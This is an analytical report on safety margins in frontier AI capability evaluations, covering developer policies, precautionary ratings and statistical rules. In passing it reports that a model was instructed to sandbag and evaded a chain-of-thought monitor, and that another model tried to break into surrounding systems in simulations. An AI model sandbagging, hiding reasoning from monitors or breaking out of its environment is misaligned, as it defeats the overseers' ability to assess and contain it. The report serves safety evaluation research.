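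The growth formula works best when progress is smooth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites research that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Individual tasks were less predictable, although scores rarely rose from guesswork to above 90% in one step. According to the paper, less predictable progress requires a wider margin, and at some point adequate protection becomes too expensive. The paper treats sudden improvements as acceptable if they are not too large, frequent or general.

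The last condition reflects the view that a jump in one narrow skill is less dangerous because an attacker would still lack other skills. That is probably true of most narrow skills, but an attacker who lacks only one skill could become dangerous if a model suddenly acquired that skill.

The paper assumes that progress is smooth relative to computing power, research effort and data, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI begins to do much of the research, capabilities could double much faster than before, and a margin based on the old doubling time would be too small. A developer can reduce this risk by testing after a set increase in computing power or research effort, as well as on fixed dates.

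### A worked example

The following calculation is only an illustration. The threshold is hypothetical, and the elicitation factor is an assumption.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 40 hours | Hypothetical |
| Measured time horizon | 214 minutes, or 3.6 hours | METR's January 2026 estimate for GPT-5 |
| Sampling factor | 2.24 | Upper bound of 480 minutes, divided by 214 |
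| Elicitation factor | 2 | Assumed |
| Growth factor | 2.83 | Tests six months apart, doubling time of four months |

The simplest method is to multiply all three factors:

2.24 × 2 × 2.83 = 12.7.

This sets the alert threshold at 40 / 12.7, or about 3.2 hours. GPT-5's 3.6 hours exceeds it, so the developer would have to act.

Multiplication allows for both errors being as large as their factors at the same time. If they are independent, this is unlikely, and the developer can instead take the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms:

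exp √[(ln 2.24)² + (ln 2)²] = 2.90.

The growth factor stays separate because it accounts for growth the developer expects, not for measurement error. The total is now 2.90 × 2.83, or 8.2, so the alert threshold is about 4.9 hours, which GPT-5 doesn't reach.

Both calculations use the same score, the same capability threshold and the same three factors. Whether the developer has to act therefore depends on the rule for combining the errors.

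The choice between the rules depends partly on how cautious the developer wants to be. Suppose each error has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its factor, the errors are independent, and their logarithms follow normal distributions. The second rule then leaves a 2.5% chance that the combined error exceeds the allowance. Multiplying the factors is much more cautious and cuts this chance to about 0.3%.

However, the errors may not be independent. Tests have few long tasks, and these may also be the tasks on which better tools and more computation help most. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two errors, the combined factor becomes

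exp √[(ln s)² + (ln e)² + 2ρ(ln s)(ln e)].

A correlation of zero gives the second rule, while a correlation of one gives simple multiplication. In this example, GPT-5 would set off the alert if the correlation were above about 0.7. A developer is unlikely to know the correlation that precisely.

The second rule also treats the elicitation gap as equally likely to make a model look too strong or too weak, when it nearly always makes the model look too weak. To correct this, a developer could separate the typical gap from the uncertainty around it. If the typical factor were 1.5 and a high estimate were 2, the developer would multiply by 1.5 in full and combine only the remaining factor of 1.33 with the sampling error. The alert threshold would then be about 4.0 hours, still slightly above GPT-5's score.

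The doubling time can matter as much as the rule. METR's data give different doubling times depending on where the trend starts.

| Doubling time | Growth factor over six months | Alert with all factors multiplied | Alert with errors combined as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 4.14 | 2.2 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Four months (the example) | 2.83 | 3.2 hours | 4.9 hours |
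| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 2.63 | 3.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.91 | 4.7 hours | 7.2 hours |

GPT-5 would set off the alert under both rules if the fastest trend is used, and under neither if the slowest is used. The fastest trend is the most recent, which is a reason to prefer it, but it is also based on fewer models.

The result also depends on METR's choice of tasks. On METR's previous task set, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes (2.3 hours), with an upper bound of 281 minutes. With the same threshold, elicitation factor and growth factor as in the example, even simple multiplication would put the alert threshold at about 3.5 hours, well above the measured time horizon.

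A developer should publish the combination rule, the period for the trend and the elicitation factor before the test, because choosing them after seeing the score would let it get almost any answer it wants. An outside evaluator could choose them instead, which would better protect against a developer that can already roughly predict its new model's score.

A cautious margin can also lead a developer to act very early. If GPT-5's measured time horizon were exactly right and time horizons doubled every four months, later models would take about 14 months to reach 40 hours. That much warning would be well worth the extra work if an alert led to a more thorough test, but if it led directly to severe restrictions, acting early could have considerable drawbacks.

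A developer can reduce its margin by testing more often or using better tests. With monthly tests, the growth factor in the example falls from 2.83 to 1.19, and simple multiplication gives an alert threshold of 7.5 hours. Adding long tasks also helps. METR's new task set reduced the sampling factor for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3, which would raise the alert threshold from 1.6 to 3.1 hours if the other figures in the example stayed the same.

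### Margins in published policies

Few policies contain enough detail for an outsider to repeat a calculation like this. The table compares the main policies and proposals.

| Policy or proposal | What it says about a margin | Does it give a size? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A buffer measured in effective compute | Yes, a factor of six |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Capabilities "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds | No |
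| Anthropic, April 2026 | A compelling argument about risk | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 and 2025 | A warning before a model reaches a threshold | No, though the 2024 version gave test intervals |
| EU Code of Practice | An appropriate margin that covers certain uncertainties | No |
| Raman and colleagues | A threshold well below human expert level | Yes, they suggest halfway |
| Anterola and colleagues, on biology | A limit on simulated uplift | Yes, at the 90th percentile |

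Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave the clearest numerical margin, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the buffer was meant to let training continue safely during the tests. If a model just missed the alert on one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next and still leave a factor of 1.5 in the buffer.

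This buffer was a growth allowance. To use it, Anthropic would have needed to know how a model with one-sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score on the test, which is hard to work out before the dangerous model exists. Any unknown elicitation gap would also use up some of the buffer.

Later versions of the policy relied more on judgement. The May 2025 wording gave no way to calculate what counted as "sufficiently far". Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.2, from April 2026, doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a biological or chemical threshold. It calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood that individuals or small teams will cause catastrophic harm. Such an argument can include evidence that a fixed score would miss, but outsiders can no longer check whether the company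 kept to a particular margin.

Anthropic's uplift trials also show why a margin matters when a result is close to the limit. Before the trials, the company set a threshold of a twofold improvement in protocol scores. Scores improved 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anterola and colleagues, the samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. A 2% margin would have put Claude Opus 4.5 over the threshold. Anthropic did not treat the result as a clean pass, and said the evidence for ruling out its higher biological threshold was "less clear" than before.

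In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It promised a buffer big enough to cover the gap between tests but didn't give its size. The framework's next version added alert thresholds but still didn't specify how far below the capability thresholds they should be.

This lack of detail is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They say thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that figure, a company can't easily show that its margin is large enough. The scores cover only what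 companies wrote down, so some companies may be more careful in practice.

### The European safety margin

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes a safety margin part of the decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the main risks, a company must define measurable levels based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then apply a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and takes into account three kinds of uncertainty:

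- Sources of risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- Assessments may be wrong because of poor elicitation, and the company should consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- Safeguards may fail because someone gets around them or turns them off.

The first two items largely overlap with the growth and elicitation factors. The third goes beyond a capability margin. If a company says a model is acceptable because its filters block 99% of dangerous requests, it also has to allow for the true figure being lower.

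The chapter gives no numbers and no rule for combining the uncertainties. A single number would make little sense for risks as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the worked example shows that, without more guidance, two companies could use the same test and make the same assumptions about each error, yet reach opposite decisions.

Some other provisions limit this freedom. The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. This provides a basis for the growth factor. Between full assessments, the company must run lighter tests at suitable points, which it can define by time, computing power or stage of development. If it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going ahead.

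Before a model goes on the market, the company must also send the AI Office a report detailing its safety margins and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office could use this report to ask how the company calculated its margins. Results under both combination rules would be particularly useful, because if the rules led to different decisions, the company's decision would depend on an assumption about independence.

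### Percentile triggers

A percentile trigger builds the margin into the decision rule. Anterola and colleagues propose one for biological uplift. Experts would give a range for how much AI increases the chance of success at each stage of an attack. A computer would repeatedly draw a value from each range and calculate the overall increase in the attacker's chance of success. The developer would act if the 90th percentile of the results were above a set limit, such as a doubling, meaning that more than 10% of the simulations exceeded that limit.

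The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates the difference this makes. Their best estimate of the uplift on a typical task was a factor of 1.42. If the logarithm of this factor is roughly normally distributed, their interval puts its 90th percentile at about 2.1. The 90th percentile would therefore trigger a twofold limit, although the best estimate would not. This doesn't mean those models met the proposed condition, which concerns a whole attack and counts only uplift at the stages that now hold attackers back.

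The choice of percentile should depend on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the model is over the threshold, F the cost of restricting a safe model and N the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

P > F / (F + N).

A trigger at the 90th percentile means acting when P is above 10%, which is right if missing a dangerous model is nine times as harmful as restricting a safe one. If it is 99 times as harmful, the developer should act when P is above 1%, which means using the 99th percentile. A serious biological attack could easily do more than nine times as much harm as a needless restriction, so the 90th percentile may not be cautious enough.

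A simulation still has to account for how errors combine, because experts who are too optimistic about one stage of an attack may be too optimistic about the others. Anterola and colleagues call their biological trigger a "target specification" because the expert estimates it needs do not yet exist.

Their cyber trigger is ready to use, but it works in the opposite direction from a safety margin. It applies when the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate on The Last Ones is above zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. They chose the lower end so that the decision would not depend on one lucky success. But they use a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success (about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so a single success still sets off the trigger. Ten failures in ten attempts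 would not set it off, even though the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

Anterola and colleagues intend their triggers as minimum standards that every company could accept, so they require clear evidence of danger. A company that wanted a safety margin would need to act earlier. For AI research, for example, they propose a trigger when a model causes progress to run at five times its normal rate for at least three months. They found that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks rose by 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of about 16 points a year. The ratio of 2.66 was well below the limit of five, but an alert set at half the limit would have gone off.

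## Decisions made when a capability cannot be ruled out

A developer can also keep a safety margin without choosing a number for it. Under precautionary classification, the developer adds safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model isn't dangerous.

Suppose the evidence is consistent with any true capability between a low value L and a high value U. A developer that waited for proof of danger would act only when L ≥ T. Under a precautionary classification, it acts when

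U ≥ T.

The safety margin is U − M, where M is the measured capability and U is the highest plausible capability. It narrows as the tests improve.

However, someone still has to decide which values are plausible. An optimistic developer can pick a low U as easily as a small m, and outsiders will find U harder to check because it is often only a judgement. The rule also can't apply to every conceivable danger, because nobody can strictly rule out that a fairly capable model would help some attacker. In practice, developers have used the rule when particular results gave them reason to worry.

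| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | Could not rule it out |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's next level of safeguards (ASL-4) | Not needed |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level in biology | Could not rule it out |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level in cyber | Could not rule it out |
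| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automation of research | Very low risk of catastrophe |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in cyber | Could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in cyber | Reached |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in biology | Not reached |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's High level in AI self-improvement | Not reached |

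### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 put the burden of proof on the company. A model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. The next set of safeguards was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), designed to withstand sophisticated attackers other than governments.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold for ordinary safeguards to be sufficient, but had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next frontier model before it knew whether that model would need them.

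Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxies, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Neither finding showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still evaluating whether it had when it released the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and the company judged that it did not come near the threshold, so the precautionary rule did not apply to it.

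The threshold was slightly unclear. Anthropic describes it in one place as significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, and in another as help to create or obtain them and also to deploy them. A model that helped with only one of these stages would meet the first description but not the second.

ASL-3 had two parts. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and exempted vetted users from some of the blocks. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls. One of them limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model, so that a thief would take longer to copy it and be easier to notice.

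Anthropic expected the safeguards to increase computing costs moderately and wrongly block some requests. It argued that acting early let it test and improve the safeguards before they were essential, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. This is a good argument for precaution when the safeguards have fairly small drawbacks and can be reversed. But to remove them, Anthropic would need the same proof of safety it lacked at the start.

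Later evidence hasn't provided that proof. Hong and colleagues included Opus 4 in their laboratory trial, but the trial was too small to show whether the models helped beginners.

### ChatGPT agent and the biology rating

In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and use other tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI defined High capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. But its previous models had already been close to that level, and OpenAI thought several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold.

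OpenAI's definition captures small improvements that accumulate across releases. According to METR, it compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021, rather than the previous model. If each of five releases improved an attacker's chances by a hypothetical 15%, no single release would look alarming, but together they would roughly double the attacker's chances (1.15⁵ ≈ 2).

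The test results were mixed:

- On virology troubleshooting, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score.
- On questions about published laboratory protocols, it had the highest score of the models compared, but it was still below the median expert.
- On questions about practical knowledge, it was above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates but below the experts' consensus answers.
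- On ten questions that required a thorough literature search, it got four right, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.

SecureBio, which ran the last of these tests, had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favoured the newer model. The product also changed during some of SecureBio's other tests and began answering after about 15 seconds, which lowered its scores and made them poor evidence that it lacked the ability.

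Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model without its usual refusals. They thought it could significantly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced user by months. The overall evidence therefore raised concern but did not establish High capability.

Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated its safeguards, which included refusals and systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

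The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical, pointing out that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls required for High models, and that the standard was too vague for an outsider to check such a claim. The criticism is fair, because the usefulness of a precautionary classification depends on the safeguards that follow it.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology the following month, again without definitive evidence. In September 2026, 14 months after the first decision, it still described Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary and said that laboratory studies might eventually change the rating.

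Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High capability. In one of them, the burden of proof affected the scoring itself. Astra scored 63% on the 60 practical-knowledge questions, but it refused many of them. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a user might get around them, and this raised the score to 90%. Astra crossed the 80% threshold only because OpenAI assumed it could have correctly answered the questions it refused.

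### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's first High rating in cyber security had a more formal basis. In November 2025, OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High but expected a model to cross the threshold soon. About three months later, it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three skills that the company had found in every past cyber incident of the relevant kind: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread damage or avoid detection. OpenAI had a test, called a canary, for each skill and regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

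If an attack requires all three skills, a model that lacks one can't carry it out, and a developer can rule out the capability. A model that passes all three tests might still fail against a defended network, so the developer can't tell whether it could carry out the attack. This reasoning assumes that every skill is necessary and that a model fails a test only because it lacks the skill. A poorly elicited model could fail a test for a skill it has and look safe.

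GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, while GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. But the two models performed equally well on professional hacking exercises, and their scores were close on CVE-Bench, which tests how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI used 34 challenges, so the three-point gap is about one challenge. That result alone would be a weak reason to treat the models differently, although OpenAI also tested them on simulated networks.

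Fortune (2026) reports that the safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. Altman announced that the model "hits" High, which was more definite than the wording in the system card.

No later test settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but newer models soon made the question less important. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the hacking exercises and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. If OpenAI had waited for proof about GPT-5.3-Codex, it might have first applied its High cyber safeguards to a considerably more capable model.

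### GPT-6 Astra

The Astra case is the only one here in which the developer later confirmed its suspicion. OpenAI made its precautionary decision in August after only a few days of tests and expert assessments. The decision brought the stricter controls forward by 25 days, while OpenAI was still developing the model and using it internally.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards during training. The company kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August, according to its later account.

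The strongest evidence came from attacks on a real browser and a real operating system in OpenAI's laboratory. Astra broke the browser in 29 hours. Experts then found that the test version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system within 12 hours. The Critical threshold requires a model to work without human intervention, so OpenAI barred the supervising experts from suggesting ideas or steering the research.

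Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges. OpenAI used different targets and gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. If OpenAI had relied only on Irregular's tests, it might well have concluded that Astra was below Critical. Astra's later success on the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network supports the higher rating.

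OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating because the company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Besides the access limits, these safeguards included encrypted copies of the model, monitors that could alert staff to stop its work, and an alignment test before internal use. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the evidence for release was weaker than before.

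### When OpenAI ruled out higher thresholds

OpenAI was less cautious in deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology. A model reaches this level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full process of making a known or new threat without human help. OpenAI used four tests, each with data from real experiments, and concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards because it fell short on all four.

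| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

These thresholds are provisional. OpenAI set three of them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing a level for those tests was difficult. For the virus shells, it relied on guidance from internal and external experts. The decision therefore depends partly on expert judgement, even where a table of scores makes it look like a measurement.

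All four tests measure skill in biological design. If an expert can't develop a new threat without that skill, low scores are good evidence that Astra hasn't reached Critical by the first route. They are much weaker evidence about the second, since someone making a known threat may not need to design anything. OpenAI has identified laboratory automation as a separate bottleneck, but none of the tests measures it.

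SecureBio's results were also less reassuring. The two versions of Astra it tested were the first models to complete its protein design task within the time and computing limits. Astra also produced the first answer to get full marks on both criteria in a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts weren't sure the answer would work in practice.

OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. For High capability, it allowed for this by counting refusals as successes and acting on what it could not rule out. For Critical capability, it used versions of Astra without the usual refusals on three of the four tests, but then checked only whether the best score, M, was below the threshold, T, and not whether U was. This probably made no difference on three of the tests, where the gaps are wide. On the virus-shell test, however, Astra reached 88%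 of the threshold, and modestly better elicitation might push it over.

Low scores are also less reliable if a model can hide what it knows. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to conceal this from a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging, which weakens any decision that depends on a low score.

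OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement included 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which was below the company's indicator for High. Fixing these bugs is closer to actual AI research than most proxy tasks, but debugging is only one part of that research.

### A staff survey in place of a benchmark

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. No ordinary benchmark measures whether a model can replace a research organisation, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

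Employees who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But they may misjudge how much the model helps them, and they are evaluating their own employer's model.

METR reviewed this part of the report, with access to some non-public material, and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

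METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing response as a negative one. To see why this could matter, take an invented example in which 15 employees are asked whether a model could do their job and all are recorded as saying no. The formula for a run of failures gives a 95% upper bound of 18% on the share of similar staff who would say yes. If one of the 15 did not answer but would have said yes, the bound should be about 28%. OpenAI did the opposite with refusals, counting these missing answers as evidence of danger. That is the better convention when the developer must show that a model is safe.

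More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that a model could substantially speed up AI research long before it could automate all of it. That acceleration could also contribute to a catastrophe, and even a perfect survey about full automation would not address this risk.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but it can't justify the original decision, because Anthropic didn't have it at the time. If the model had been more dangerous, the same kind of evidence would have arrived too late.

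METR recommended larger surveys with different framing and more detailed answers, as well as other evidence that could give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report and prepared an updated review to match. METR's review therefore seems to have improved the argument, but too late to affect the release.

### Whether the caution lasted

Developers have kept their precautionary ratings longer than a sceptic might have expected, but they have also changed the policies and tests behind those ratings. The best-known dispute is over Anthropic's promise, in its first policy of September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

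*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model in May 2025 without having publicly defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy defined a higher weapons threshold, quoted by METR, as the ability to substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The company therefore had a stated capability to compare Opus 4 with when it ruled out ASL-4. But its original promise would have let outsiders see the next set of safeguards before a model needed them, and replacing the policy alone could not preserve that benefit.

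Ruling out the higher threshold also became harder once Claude Opus 4.5's protocol scores came very close to Anthropic's limit. Anthropic then rewrote its policy in February 2026, and by April the policy relied on a compelling argument about risk rather than on test results specified in advance.

This change makes sense because a fixed score can become meaningless when a test saturates. But the change also makes the quality of the argument much more important, and METR's review shows that a company can reach a plausible conclusion with inadequate evidence.

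OpenAI has also changed its baselines. For the virology questions, it used an average human score of 40% in July 2025, a median expert score of 22% in February 2026, and a threshold of 31%, based on the 80th percentile of experts, in September. The set of questions also shrank from 350 to 322, so these figures don't show whether the standard became stricter or looser. Astra scored 56%, above all three baselines, even before OpenAI adjusted for refusals, so the choice of baseline didn't affect its result.

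Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argue that unless companies record changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. They also note that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could allow the whole industry to become less careful.

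A company can make such changes easier to judge by applying the old and new tests to the same model. OpenAI did this when it retired two of its tests for Critical biological capability. One used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers, so a high score might have reflected that model's mistakes. In the other, some early versions of OpenAI's models used the name of a variable to work out how many answers were correct. Astra scored well below the thresholds on both, so the change of tests did not decide its rating.

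## Whether a margin can replace a missing test

A developer with no good test for a danger can still set its capability threshold well below the level it fears and hope the gap is wide enough. Raman and colleagues recommend "highly conservative" thresholds because risk estimates are uncertain, evaluators may not bring out a model's full ability, and the list of possible harms keeps growing.

Raman and colleagues would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than precise ones later, mainly because safeguards that arrive after a catastrophe are too late. Developers are already releasing models despite having little evidence about severe risks from AI. For example, the paper would set a threshold at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a weapon. A novice who can't get the materials may pose almost no danger even with that help, but nobody can reliably estimate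 the novice's chance of success. Raman and colleagues also think a threshold should be stricter when the people setting it have considered fewer ways a model could cause harm, which would make the margin an explicit substitute for the missing analysis.

They don't want thresholds so low that any detectable improvement counts as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason to use insensitive tests. A small improvement should instead lead to more testing and more work on safeguards.

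Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their argument has a limit, because measuring a model's dangerous capabilities may become impossible if the model can reliably tell a test from real use. They therefore treat persistent deception of evaluators as an intolerable risk in its own right. This is better than widening the margin on the other tests, because evaluators can learn little about how wide the margin should be from a score that the model chose.

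### When a margin protects people

A margin on a test score protects people only if:

- Its size reflects how wrong the score could be.
- The score rises as the real danger rises.
- Someone acts differently once a model's score falls within the margin.

The size is hard to choose when evaluators don't know what they have missed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cyber security. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A developer that had multiplied the first score by ten as a precaution would have expected 50%, and would still have been wrong. A factor of 20 would have been enough, but nobody could have known that before the better result.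 (METR's highest and lowest time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by an even larger factor.)

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a theoretical model to explore how such errors grow. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, such as 0 to 10, and let k be the rate at which tests detect them at each level. If k is the same everywhere, the tests underestimate a highly capable model by an average of about

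1/k.

When k is 0.5, the average underestimate is two levels, so a developer could add two levels to each result and be roughly right on average. But tests for the most dangerous abilities may be the hardest to build. If k drops to 0.1 above level 6, the average underestimate for a model at level 10 rises to about 4.6 levels, so the two-level margin is much too small.

In one of their examples, a drop like this raises the chance of completely missing that a model has crossed a level 5 threshold from just under 10% to 40%. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, the chance is above 80%. A lower threshold helps because the tests have more opportunities to detect that a model has crossed it. This is the best theoretical support for Raman's approach, but it assumes that dangers come in order on one scale.

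A model's test score may not rise with the danger it poses. Developers often look for precursors, which are skills they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can ensure that skills appear in this order. A single improvement in training could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. In that case, even a very low alert threshold on the precursor would give no warning.

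A developer that relies on a margin also needs a plan for responding when risk is likely to exceed its limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what a good plan might look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The developer keeps paying people to attack the safeguards after release and uses the results to estimate the risk. If it predicts that the risk will exceed its limit, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

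The developer checks whether a month is short enough by simulating a sudden failure of all the safeguards. In the published example, the risk takes three months to reach the limit because novices need time to carry out an attack, so the developer has two months to spare. The figures are only illustrative, but this margin is meant to allow for a specific failure and give the developer time for a specific response.

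Clymer and colleagues admit that the plan would fail against an attack that takes only a few days. It would also fail if the developer reacted to a worrying estimate by redefining its threshold, which is why unexplained changes to published policies matter.

### Software that has not failed yet

Engineers who build critical software have long had to meet requirements they can't test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the rule that an airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The rule excluded software faults, but they thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantified the other risks.

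The requirement is not excessive. If one critical system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The difficulty is proving that software meets the requirement. If a system runs for T hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about

3/T per hour,

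by the same reasoning as for a model that fails every attempt at a task. To show a rate below one in a billion, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years.

Failure-free running is weak evidence in another way too. Suppose an engineer has no other information and initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

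T / (T + t).

A system that has run perfectly for a year therefore has only a 50% chance of running perfectly for another year.

Finding and fixing faults helps, but with diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

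A safety margin makes the testing problem worse because it increases the evidence an engineer needs without providing any. An engineer who wants a tenfold margin has to show a failure rate below one in ten billion per hour, which takes 30 billion hours of testing.

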